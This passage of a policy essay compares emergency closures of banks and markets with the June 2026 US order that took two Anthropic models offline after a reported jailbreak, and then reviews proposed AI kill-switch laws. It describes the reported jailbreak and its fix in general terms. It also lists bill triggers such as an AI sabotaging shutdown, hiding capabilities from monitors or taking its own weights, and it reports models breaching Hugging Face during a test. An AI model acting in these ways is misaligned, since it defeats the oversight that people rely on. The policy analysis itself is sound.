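Argentina could not create dollars, and Cyprus and Greece could not create euros without the ECB's consent. The officials who closed the banks or limited withdrawals therefore could not restore normal banking on their own. They needed agreement from creditors, the ECB or their own parliaments, and any end date they announced was a guess about when they would get it.

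A severe crisis may both last longer and be harder to plan for, so these cases don't prove that the missing plans caused the delays. But the timing in Cyprus and Greece suggests that they did. Cypriot banks stayed shut while politicians had no workable plan, and reopened three days after they agreed on one. Greek banks reopened a week after the July deal. Both countries spent most of the closure waiting for an agreement rather than on the practical work of reopening.

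The controls lasted much longer than the closures because lifting them depended on savers' confidence, which officials could not order. The controls also made that confidence hard to measure. If people withdraw little money under a €60 limit, they may have calmed down, or they may be taking out all they can. A government that lifts a limit too early risks another run, for which it will get the blame. If it keeps the limit too long, the harm is spread thinly across many people, so it has good reason to wait.

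### Hong Kong's four-day closure

Hong Kong's share index, the Hang Seng, fell about 11 percent on 19 October 1987. News of the record fall in New York arrived overnight. The stock exchange's chairman, Ronald Li, told the government he would ask the exchange's governing committee to stop trading for the rest of the week. Officials doubted that the exchange needed to close for so long, but the committee met at 8:30 the next morning and voted to close it for four days. The Financial Secretary later told the Legislative Council of Hong Kong (1987) that the exchange had not needed the government's approval.

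The committee's stated reasons appear in the official inquiry's account, reprinted in the Securities and Futures Commission's *The Closure of the Stock Exchange of Hong Kong*. The committee feared panic selling and bank runs, wanted time to settle a backlog of over 250,000 trades, and worried about whether the exchange's own members had enough cash. This last concern was legitimate, since a broker's failure can spread, but it also meant that a committee of market insiders was protecting its members at the expense of investors who wanted to sell.

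The futures exchange closed for the same four days and was in worse trouble. Many customers had bet on rising share prices and now refused to pay their losses. A guarantee company was supposed to cover such defaults, but it had only HK$22.5 million in capital and reserves. After the fall of 19 October, futures brokers had to put up another HK$382 million in deposits, and at the close of the next day they still owed HK$108 million of it. Professional traders on the other side of the contracts owned shares worth HK$5 billion to HK$6 billion as a hedge. If the futures market collapsed, they would have to sell those shares, which could bring down the stock market too.

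Nobody had a plan for this when the exchanges closed. The government hired a London merchant bank on 22 October, and over the weekend they arranged a HK$2 billion loan to the guarantee company, half of it public money. The professional traders promised not to sell the shares they held as a hedge unless they also closed their futures positions. Both markets reopened on Monday 26 October, as announced.

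The Hang Seng fell 1,120 points that day, or 33 percent. The government and three banks had to arrange another HK$2 billion that evening, although the guarantee company never used it. Some of the fall reflected a week of losses in other markets, so the closure did not cause all of it. But investors had also been unable to sell for four days, and nearly all of the territory's unit trusts (pooled investment funds) had stopped repaying their customers. The closure gave officials time to save the futures market, but it did little to calm shareholders.

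Hong Kong's closure is therefore an exception to the pattern of the bank closures, since it began without a plan and still ended on time. The government had a great advantage over Greece or Cyprus because it could lend its own money without asking foreign creditors. The fixed reopening date probably also helped, because brokers, banks and officials had to agree over a single weekend.

The governor appointed a committee under Ian Hay Davison to review the exchanges. A British minister told Parliament that the committee's main task was to recommend reforms "rather than to allocate blame" (Hansard, 1987). But the committee also found that an inside group had treated the stock exchange as "a private club" instead of a public utility. It recommended an independent element on the exchange's governing body, professional staff who did not answer to a few brokers, and a single regulator outside the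 civil service. The government set up that regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission, in 1989.

The anti-corruption agency arrested Li in January 1988. It had been investigating in secret for several months, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Hong Kong stock market and exchange rate* (1988). In 1990 a court convicted him of taking bribes, in the form of shares from companies that wanted the exchange to approve their listings. The case had nothing to do with the closure, and it doesn't show that he halted trading on the exchange for his own benefit. But Li was also an active investor in the market he ran, as Eric Ellis' *HONG KONG'S LI ARRESTED* reported at the time, and even an honest chairman in his position would have found it hard to show that the closure was only for the public's good.

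### How London stopped the nickel market

The London Metal Exchange (LME) is the main market for industrial metals. Its sister company, LME Clear, stands between every buyer and seller and pays if either side fails to. It protects itself by collecting margin, a deposit that grows with a trader's losses.

In early 2022 several firms held large short positions in nickel, so they would lose money if its price rose. One was Tsingshan, a Chinese company and one of the world's biggest nickel producers. According to *Lessons From Trade Cancellation at the LME in March 2022* (Heilbron, 2025), about 80 percent of its position was in private trades that it had not reported to LME Clear.

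After Russia invaded Ukraine, traders worried about the supply of nickel. The price closed at $28,919 a tonne on Friday 4 March and at $48,078 on Monday. Early on Tuesday it reached $101,365. Firms with short positions were buying nickel to limit their losses, which drove the price up further and increased their margin calls. By 7 a.m. the price had dropped to about $80,000. Even at that price, a firm that was short 1,000 tonnes would have needed about $32 million more in margin than at Monday's close.

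The Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024) describes what followed. LME Clear calculated that its members would owe $19.75 billion by 9 a.m. and expected at least five of them to default. The LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, suspended nickel trading at 8:15, for at least the rest of the day. He and more than 20 colleagues then spent 52 minutes discussing what to do about the trades already made that morning. They had four options:

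- Let the trades stand and calculate margin from their prices, which risked the mass default they feared.
- Let the trades stand but calculate margin from Monday's closing price, which would have cut the bill to $570 million.
- Let the trades stand at adjusted prices, which would have bound people to deals they had never agreed to.
- Cancel the trades.

At 12:05 the LME announced that it was cancelling every nickel trade made since midnight. The trades were worth about $12 billion, according to the High Court's judgment in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2023).

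The market stayed closed until 16 March. By then Tsingshan's banks had agreed to support the company, and Chamberlain judged that orderly trading could resume. As in Greece, the closure lasted until someone other than the institution that ordered it supplied the money.

### Who gained from the cancellation

The traders who had sold nickel at Tuesday's high prices lost their profits. Elliott, an American investment firm, put its loss at $456 million, and Jane Street, a trading firm, put its loss at $15 million. The buyers in these trades avoided equal losses. Heilbron estimates that the cancellation erased $1.3 billion of profit and loss in total.

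Firms with short positions also gained in a way this figure does not capture. LME Clear went back to calculating margin from Monday's price, so these firms no longer had to find billions of dollars that morning. At the peak, Tsingshan's position showed a loss of more than $10 billion, according to the South China Morning Post. Four months later the price had fallen and the company had closed nearly all of the position, at a loss of about $1 billion.

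Critics called the cancellation a "multibillion-dollar bailout" for Tsingshan. In evidence quoted in the South China Morning Post's *LME's nickel-crisis decision at heart of dispute in UK judicial review*, Chamberlain denied this and said he had not known that the company was in difficulty or how large its private trades were. The LME's lawyer told the court that the exchange had received data on those trades only several days later (Insurance Journal, 2023). Newspapers had already reported on Tsingshan's short position, but without the details.

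The LME's own interests are harder to dismiss. The LME and LME Clear are profit-making companies with the same owner. If members had defaulted, LME Clear could have lost some of its own capital, and Heilbron notes that 12 of its 45 clearing members could have defaulted in its worst scenario. Members worried about their margin bills had been calling Chamberlain since about 6 a.m. The LME did not ask Elliott for its view, but according to Elliott's lawyers, at least one of the members who called urged the LME to cancel the trades.

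The decision may still have been right. Defaults on that scale could have hurt traders in every metal, and LME Clear would have had to buy nickel to close the failed members' positions, pushing the price up again. But the exchange could have chosen other remedies, and the one it chose put the cost on sellers who were not its members.

### What the courts decided

Elliott and Jane Street argued that the cancellation was unlawful and sought damages for violations of their property rights. The High Court ruled for the LME on every point in November 2023. Only Elliott appealed, and it lost in October 2024. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in January 2025. Three other groups of investors then dropped their claims, according to the London Metal Exchange's *Judicial review*.

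Elliott's best argument was that the exchange could have let the trades stand and used Monday's price for margin. The Court of Appeal thought it rational to reject this option, because LME Clear would have had to guarantee trades at prices up to $100,000 with deposits based on less than half that. Elliott also argued that suspending trading had removed the urgency, so the LME had time to hear from those who would lose by the cancellation. The judges disagreed, because members could still trade other metals while their nickel losses were unsettled, and few would have discussed their positions or the risk of default at an open meeting.

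The High Court had given the LME wide discretion over whom to consult, partly because Elliott had agreed to trade under its rules. But the Court of Appeal said that judges must decide for themselves whether a procedure was fair, and that signing a contract does not weaken this protection. It still found the LME's procedure fair. The LME had announced at 8:15 that it might reverse the trades, and Elliott could not name anything it would have said in the next four hours that might have changed the result.

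The court also rejected the charge of favouritism, finding that the LME had acted "in the interest of the market as a whole". Elliott had not alleged bad faith. Judges in such a case consider whether a decision was rational and served a proper purpose, so the ruling left open the critics' question of whether somebody with nothing at stake would have chosen the same option. *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (Tobin and Desai, 2023) reports that, after the first ruling, Jane Street still insisted that an exchange should cancel good-faith trades only after "rigorous analysis".

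### The regulator's fine

In March 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the LME £9.2 million for poor controls before the suspension, its first fine against a British exchange. The FCA did not find that the suspension or the cancellation was wrong.

Like the American stock exchanges, the LME used price bands. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) describes how junior staff in Hong Kong switched them off at 4:49 that Tuesday morning, with nickel at $60,000. They had learned in training to treat the bands mainly as a defence against mistakes, and these trades were deliberate. The price rose by more than $40,000 in the next 79 minutes. The staff did not tell senior managers, who were off duty in London and did not find out the bands were off until around the next day. The LME then took more than two months to tell the FCA, though the FCA did not suggest it meant to mislead.

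The Court of Appeal held that this knowledge would not have changed the decision, because the market was disorderly whatever the cause. Although that may be right in law, the exchange had helped to create the emergency and then decided who would pay for it. Heilbron worries that a clearing house will watch its members' risks less carefully if an exchange can cancel trades whenever large losses threaten. He also found that big American banks lowered their credit ratings of LME Clear after the crisis, and that investors traded less nickel on the LME after the market reopened.

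A neutral official might have made the same choices as Chamberlain and attracted less suspicion, but would have needed to understand the market well enough to act before 9 a.m. A formula avoids the problem of motive because no official chooses when to stop trading. When China's circuit breaker worked badly in 2016, critics blamed its thresholds. A formula could have halted nickel early on Tuesday, but someone would still have had to decide which trades should stand and when the banks' support for Tsingshan was enough to reopen the market.

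## The 18-day shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring it from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models without a license. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched the models off for everyone. As in the London nickel market, the people in charge had only hours to decide, and much of their information came from a company with its own interests. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, though nothing in the letter required it to.

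### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model is unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, so Anthropic offered Mythos only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defensive work. It released Fable to the general public with filters that block most hacking-related requests. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government about the release several times beforehand and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

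On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The administration may have prompted Amazon's report. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked for feedback.

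On Friday senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and urged the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The company did not comply, and the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, followed.

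When Amodei read the letter, he realised that it effectively meant taking the models offline and called Lutnick back. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The worldwide shutdown was therefore intended, although the order formally covered only foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The think tank R Street points out that a company can't tell an engineer's nationality from a login in San Francisco. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models kept running.

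### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's account on X. He said a trusted partner of both sides had broken through Fable's safeguards, and Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Officials said they had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, about Amazon's findings and believed they had proof. One called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to a Politico report quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

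Another reported reason was officials' suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*). The basis for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

Anthropic thought the directive was based on a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read particular code and fix any flaws. It said the few flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's later account, acknowledges that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every model Anthropic tested could produce the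 same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a lot of money at stake, but outsiders backed it up. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what "normal defenders would ask AI". About 80 security executives and experts argued in an open letter that the models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. They asked for an open, scientific process in future. Many of them may not have seen Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence about the state of the field than about this flaw.

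The government had a reasonable answer to the comparison with other models. An administration official told Axios that those models did not reach the level Mythos had set. If so, the worry was less about what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable than about what someone else might get out of it by the same method. Getting past a weak model's filters exposes very little, whatever the first person to do it finds.

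Anthropic replied that it had set Fable's filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so a user could get some blocked requests answered without coming close to the dangerous abilities the filters guarded. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of those abilities. Settling the dispute would require evidence of how much Amazon's technique could unlock, and officials have described their own tests only in general terms.

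### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, decided Anthropic's changes weren't good enough, and the company made more.

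The main fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says it stops Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That seems inconsistent with CAISI's rejection of the first fixes, but strong safeguards can still have a gap worth closing.

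On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for more than 100 listed US companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed off, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, but only for users the government had approved.

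Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. His letter listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement was more specific:

- It would give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test them before release.
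- It would quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and misuse.
- It would set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with other companies towards a voluntary security standard.

Some of this continued nearly two years of existing cooperation, so the order can't take credit for all of it.

Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos returned only to the approved American organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other partners, including those abroad. Those partners remained without access after the order ended, much as trading in a stock does not always resume when an SEC suspension expires.

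### What an "is informed" letter normally does

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. It usually publishes rules stating what needs a license. It can act faster by privately telling one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that a rule would involve.

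Such letters are normally narrow, but the June letter covered every foreign national in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before issuing a public rule. In 2022, for example, chip companies received letters before that October's restrictions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023).

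Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, which applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in China, Russia and a few other countries. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

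Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the bureau, defended the process before a House committee in July. He testified that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. Imposing the restriction therefore required fewer agencies than deciding on an exception to it normally would.

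Kessler may be right about such letters in general. But four House members, two from each party, had already asked whether the 2018 act required an interagency process and public notice before the department could treat the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

Kessler also told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to CAISI as the body that does such work. The letter came less than a day after Amazon's warning, so any new tests must have been quick, though the government had already helped to test Fable's safeguards before the release.

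### Whether using a model is an export

When someone in Toronto sends Fable a question, the model's weights stay on the company's servers and only the answer crosses the border. The department had to treat this as exporting the model. For foreigners inside the United States, it relied on the idea of a deemed export, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as sending it to that person's home country.

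Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a model counts as a release. A user never sees the weights or the source code, and in 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to a technology alone does not release it. The bureau had also classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Mayer Brown adds that three of the bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, took the same view of remote access to software and were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill called the Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

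The department's best reply probably rests on distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and using the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If a user can extract much of a model's ability through its answers, the line between using a model and taking it is less clear. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering software. The deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though programmers can laboriously work back from them to the source code.

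Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought it at least plausible that the government had the authority. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include some of a model's answers, such as working code for a cyberattack. But a ban on those answers would not justify a ban on all foreign use unless Fable's filters were too weak to block them, which was the point in dispute.

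Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June, arguing that it exceeded every power the department could claim. Legion also relied, as three justices had in the tariff case, on the principle that Congress must speak clearly when it hands over important powers. The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, which may make it harder to get a ruling. Samuel Sloan overcame the same difficulty in his case against the SEC by showing that the agency might well suspend the shares again. Legion could point out that Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

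### An order with no end date

| Part | Order of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An "unacceptable risk" of use by certain foreign military intelligence services; Lutnick gave no supporting facts |
| Decision-maker | The commerce secretary, at the president's direction |
| Scope | Access by any foreign national to two models; in practice, all use of them |
| Time limit | None |
| Renewal | Unnecessary |
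| Restart | A license, or a later letter from the department; no published conditions |
| Review | An appeal within the department, or a lawsuit on limited grounds; no hearing |

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would need a license "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report on the unpublished letter. The regulation he cited sets no time limit either. The 2018 act refers to "interim" controls, but Lutnick gave no end date for them.

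He explained how to apply for a license, but the regulation requires officials to start from a presumption of refusal. He set no conditions for lifting the order. The four House members asked on 18 June what the criteria were, how long a decision would take and who would make it. Anthropic presumably learned in the daily talks what officials wanted, but its customers could not tell how close the two sides were to an agreement.

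The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeal from an administrative action* generally lets anyone directly harmed by a bureau decision ask the under secretary to reconsider it. In this case that meant Kessler, who works for Lutnick and had joined some of the calls with Amodei. Courts offered little more recourse, because U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), a section of the export-control law, exempts most such decisions from the act that normally lets people challenge an agency in court. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't make the ordinary claim that a decision was arbitrary, which even a company suspended by the SEC can make.

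In his 30 June letter ending the order, Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that he did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal if he reimposed them.

### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic had kept the weights, so it could restore the models quickly once it had permission, but users could not recover the lost time. Legion told the court that losing Fable was threatening its survival. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals in his country had been piloting the model. The shutdown also affected the NSA, which had been using Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Customers could switch to weaker models, which must have limited the damage for many of them.

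Some harmful effects continued after 1 July. The new classifier blocks more harmless programming requests than the old safeguards did. Politicians in France and Britain took the shutdown as proof that their countries should not depend on technology that Washington can switch off. Even though the order was brief, it may have done lasting damage to trust in American technology. Other American companies also took note. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and said it did not want this to become the normal way of releasing models.

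### Whether the order worked

The argument for the order is strongest if Sacks's account is right. Officials believed that hundreds of millions of people had access to a powerful hacking tool with faulty safeguards. They asked the company to withdraw it, the company refused, and they had no law written for the purpose. The order cut off everyone's access to the model within five hours. Government testers then rejected fixes that Anthropic had thought sufficient, approved better ones, and restored access to the most important defenders first. Within three weeks the public had the model again, with a stronger filter and a promise of earlier testing next time. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent legal process.

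The order's safety benefit is harder to judge. If weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report, closing this gap in Fable did little to stop attackers. The two weeks of joint work on the jailbreak may still have improved the safeguards, but Anthropic could perhaps have made the same changes while Fable stayed online.

Critics had several reasons to call the order arbitrary. R Street objected that the department had published no criteria and had acted against one company on a third party's claim. Only ten days before the department acted, the president had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing and ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court, after refusing to let it use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the shutdown, although Sacks denied that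 it was related to that dispute.

The most persuasive criticism holds whatever anyone's motives were. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that even if the government was right about the flaw, nobody independent had to confirm it and no official had to put the finding in writing. This seems right, since officials could have ordered the shutdown just as quickly and published an unclassified summary of their reasons a week later.

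Rasser would instead begin with a 72-hour review of the claim, followed by a temporary order and a written decision within 30 days. If officials missed a deadline, the order would lapse. The review might have shown that a patch was enough. But if the jailbreak was as dangerous as the government believed, attackers would have had up to three more days to use it.

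## Bills that would let governments shut down AI models

The Commerce Department shut down Fable and Mythos with an export law because no American law gave it a direct power over AI models. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would create such a power. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, says the bill deals with the problems behind both episodes, though on a close reading it might not have applied to either.

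### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), now before the U.S. Congress, would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models. It would also let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so in an emergency.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company offers the system to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' income. The department would update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and then every year.

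Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model answering requests, cut off all its users, block a particular account or pattern of use, or shut the system down. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the department, would write the detailed rules. It would have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

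The emergency power depends on a "covered incident", of which there are four kinds:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
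- A loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

The secretary, acting through CISA's director, decides whether an incident has occurred. The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but does not need their agreement. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". If a model misbehaved for only one customer, the secretary would probably have to block that use before cutting off everyone. The test does not mention the harm an order could do to people who rely on the model. CISA must consider possible disruption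 to critical infrastructure when it writes the general rules, but the bill does not repeat that duty for emergency orders.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of how the system ran. This lets investigators find out what went wrong and allows the model to be switched back on. The company must also tell users about the order where it can, and CISA must check that the company has complied. Defying an order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, which would reach $500 million, the bill's revenue threshold, in 25 days.

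### How a company could challenge an order

Suppose the secretary orders a shutdown at noon on a Monday. The company has 48 hours, until noon on Wednesday, to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the model stays off in the meantime. If the company files at the last moment, the secretary has five days to answer, until noon the next Monday. If the secretary doesn't answer by then, the request counts as refused.

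That rule is better for the company than having no deadline. Nano Magic waited more than four years for the SEC to answer its petition. Under the rule, the company would know the outcome within a week, although the secretary could refuse without giving a reason.

The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order, and the bill does not require it to wait for the secretary's answer first. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. Only the company can use these two routes, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech would need another basis for a lawsuit.

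The larger problem is that the bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting one. The 48-hour window for requesting reconsideration makes this worse, because a company will often need longer to find and fix a fault and show that the model is safe. The bill gives it no later chance to ask. The secretary could still choose to lift the order, as Lutnick did in June, but would not have to review it or explain why it was still needed. The secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and requires only one.

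### Whether it would have covered the cases behind it

The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The exclusion for testing might therefore have ruled out an order. The department could have argued that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the models had left that environment. This seems a fair reading, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion still applied.

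The bill would be harder to apply to Fable, because a jailbreak alone is not one of the four kinds of incident. The secretary must also find that an incident "has occurred", so could not act on a warning that one is likely. The bill refers to credible risk only where it describes the controls that companies may have to build, although Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised it for letting the government act when a system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

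Congress may want a narrow emergency power after an order that many people thought arbitrary. But the bill leaves the export-control law unchanged, so officials who could not meet the bill's conditions could try to use that law again. The new limits would then do little to restrain them.

The government may also find out about problems late, since the bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it.

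The bill had 11 cosponsors by 5 October, two of them Republicans, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and no senator appears to have introduced a companion bill. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu is also drafting a broader bill on testing and auditing AI. He objects to federal rules that would stop states from setting stricter ones. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill, contains such rules.

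### The British amendment

A British proposal came slightly earlier. By 3 June 2026, before the shutdown of Fable, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed adding a last-resort shutdown power to a government cyber security bill. He worked on the proposal with the campaign group ControlAI, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The amendment's text, in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), lists 11 supporters, including Labour and Conservative MPs.

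The amendment, known as new clause 12, would have let ministers make regulations allowing the secretary of state to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them. The secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network.
- An AI system running in a data centre had caused or contributed to this.
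- The result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

This test is stricter than the American one in most respects, since hidden behaviour or an unintended goal would not be enough to meet it, but a minister could act before anyone had died.

Under the clause, a data centre would also have to complete a "post-mortem" process before resuming work, which included reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent another. Operators would have to hold regular emergency exercises. Within seven days of an order, the secretary of state would have to give Parliament the reasons for it and try to arrange a debate in each House. Like the American bill, however, the clause had no time limit.

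It also offered a limited right of appeal. Operators could appeal to the High Court when officials used enforcement powers, such as closing premises, against somebody they believed was breaking the rules. The court could cancel or change what the officials had done, and award compensation. The clause does not say that an operator who obeys a shutdown order has the same right, though the ordinary law on challenging ministers' decisions might help.

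The Commons debated the clause along with many others on 16 June, and the bill went to the House of Lords the next day, evidently without it. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones then proposed a similar power in the Lords. He called it a "vital safety net" and said ministers should use it only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected the idea in September. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking a model at home would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. The BBC report, quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), said the rejection made the proposal unlikely to become law.

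The government proposed a different power in the same bill. Under its amendments in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), ministers could tell a provider of essential services to stop using or disable a supplier's product that posed a risk to national security. The wording is broad enough to cover an AI model, so an electricity company might have to stop using a model that everyone else in Britain could keep using.

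Such a direction would have to be necessary and proportionate. Ministers would normally have to consult the organisation and the supplier first and state their reasons, but they could skip both steps, and keep the direction secret, on national security grounds. They would have to specify when a direction starts, but would not have to specify when it ends. In October the government added a clause that would let it inspect and test AI companies' models, including those of foreign companies. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, complained that Parliament would have only about a day to examine the clause.

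### Europe's existing power

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, which is already law, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model, recall it or withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026, a provider that ignores such a request has risked a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can begin with a "structured dialogue" and accept binding promises from the company instead. This process suits a dispute over whether a model meets the rules better than it suits a fast-spreading attack.

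| Part | US AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | UK new clause 12 (proposed) | EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident has occurred outside testing | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped compromise a network and created a catastrophic risk | The Commission thinks the measure necessary and appropriate |
| Decision-maker | The secretary of homeland security, after consulting two other officials | The secretary of state | The European Commission |
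| Scope | Proportionate action on one company's system, up to a full shutdown | Data centres, or AI systems running in them | A model's availability on the EU market |
| Time limit | None | None | None |
| Renewal | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Restart | No conditions | An incident report and steps to prevent a recurrence | No set procedure |
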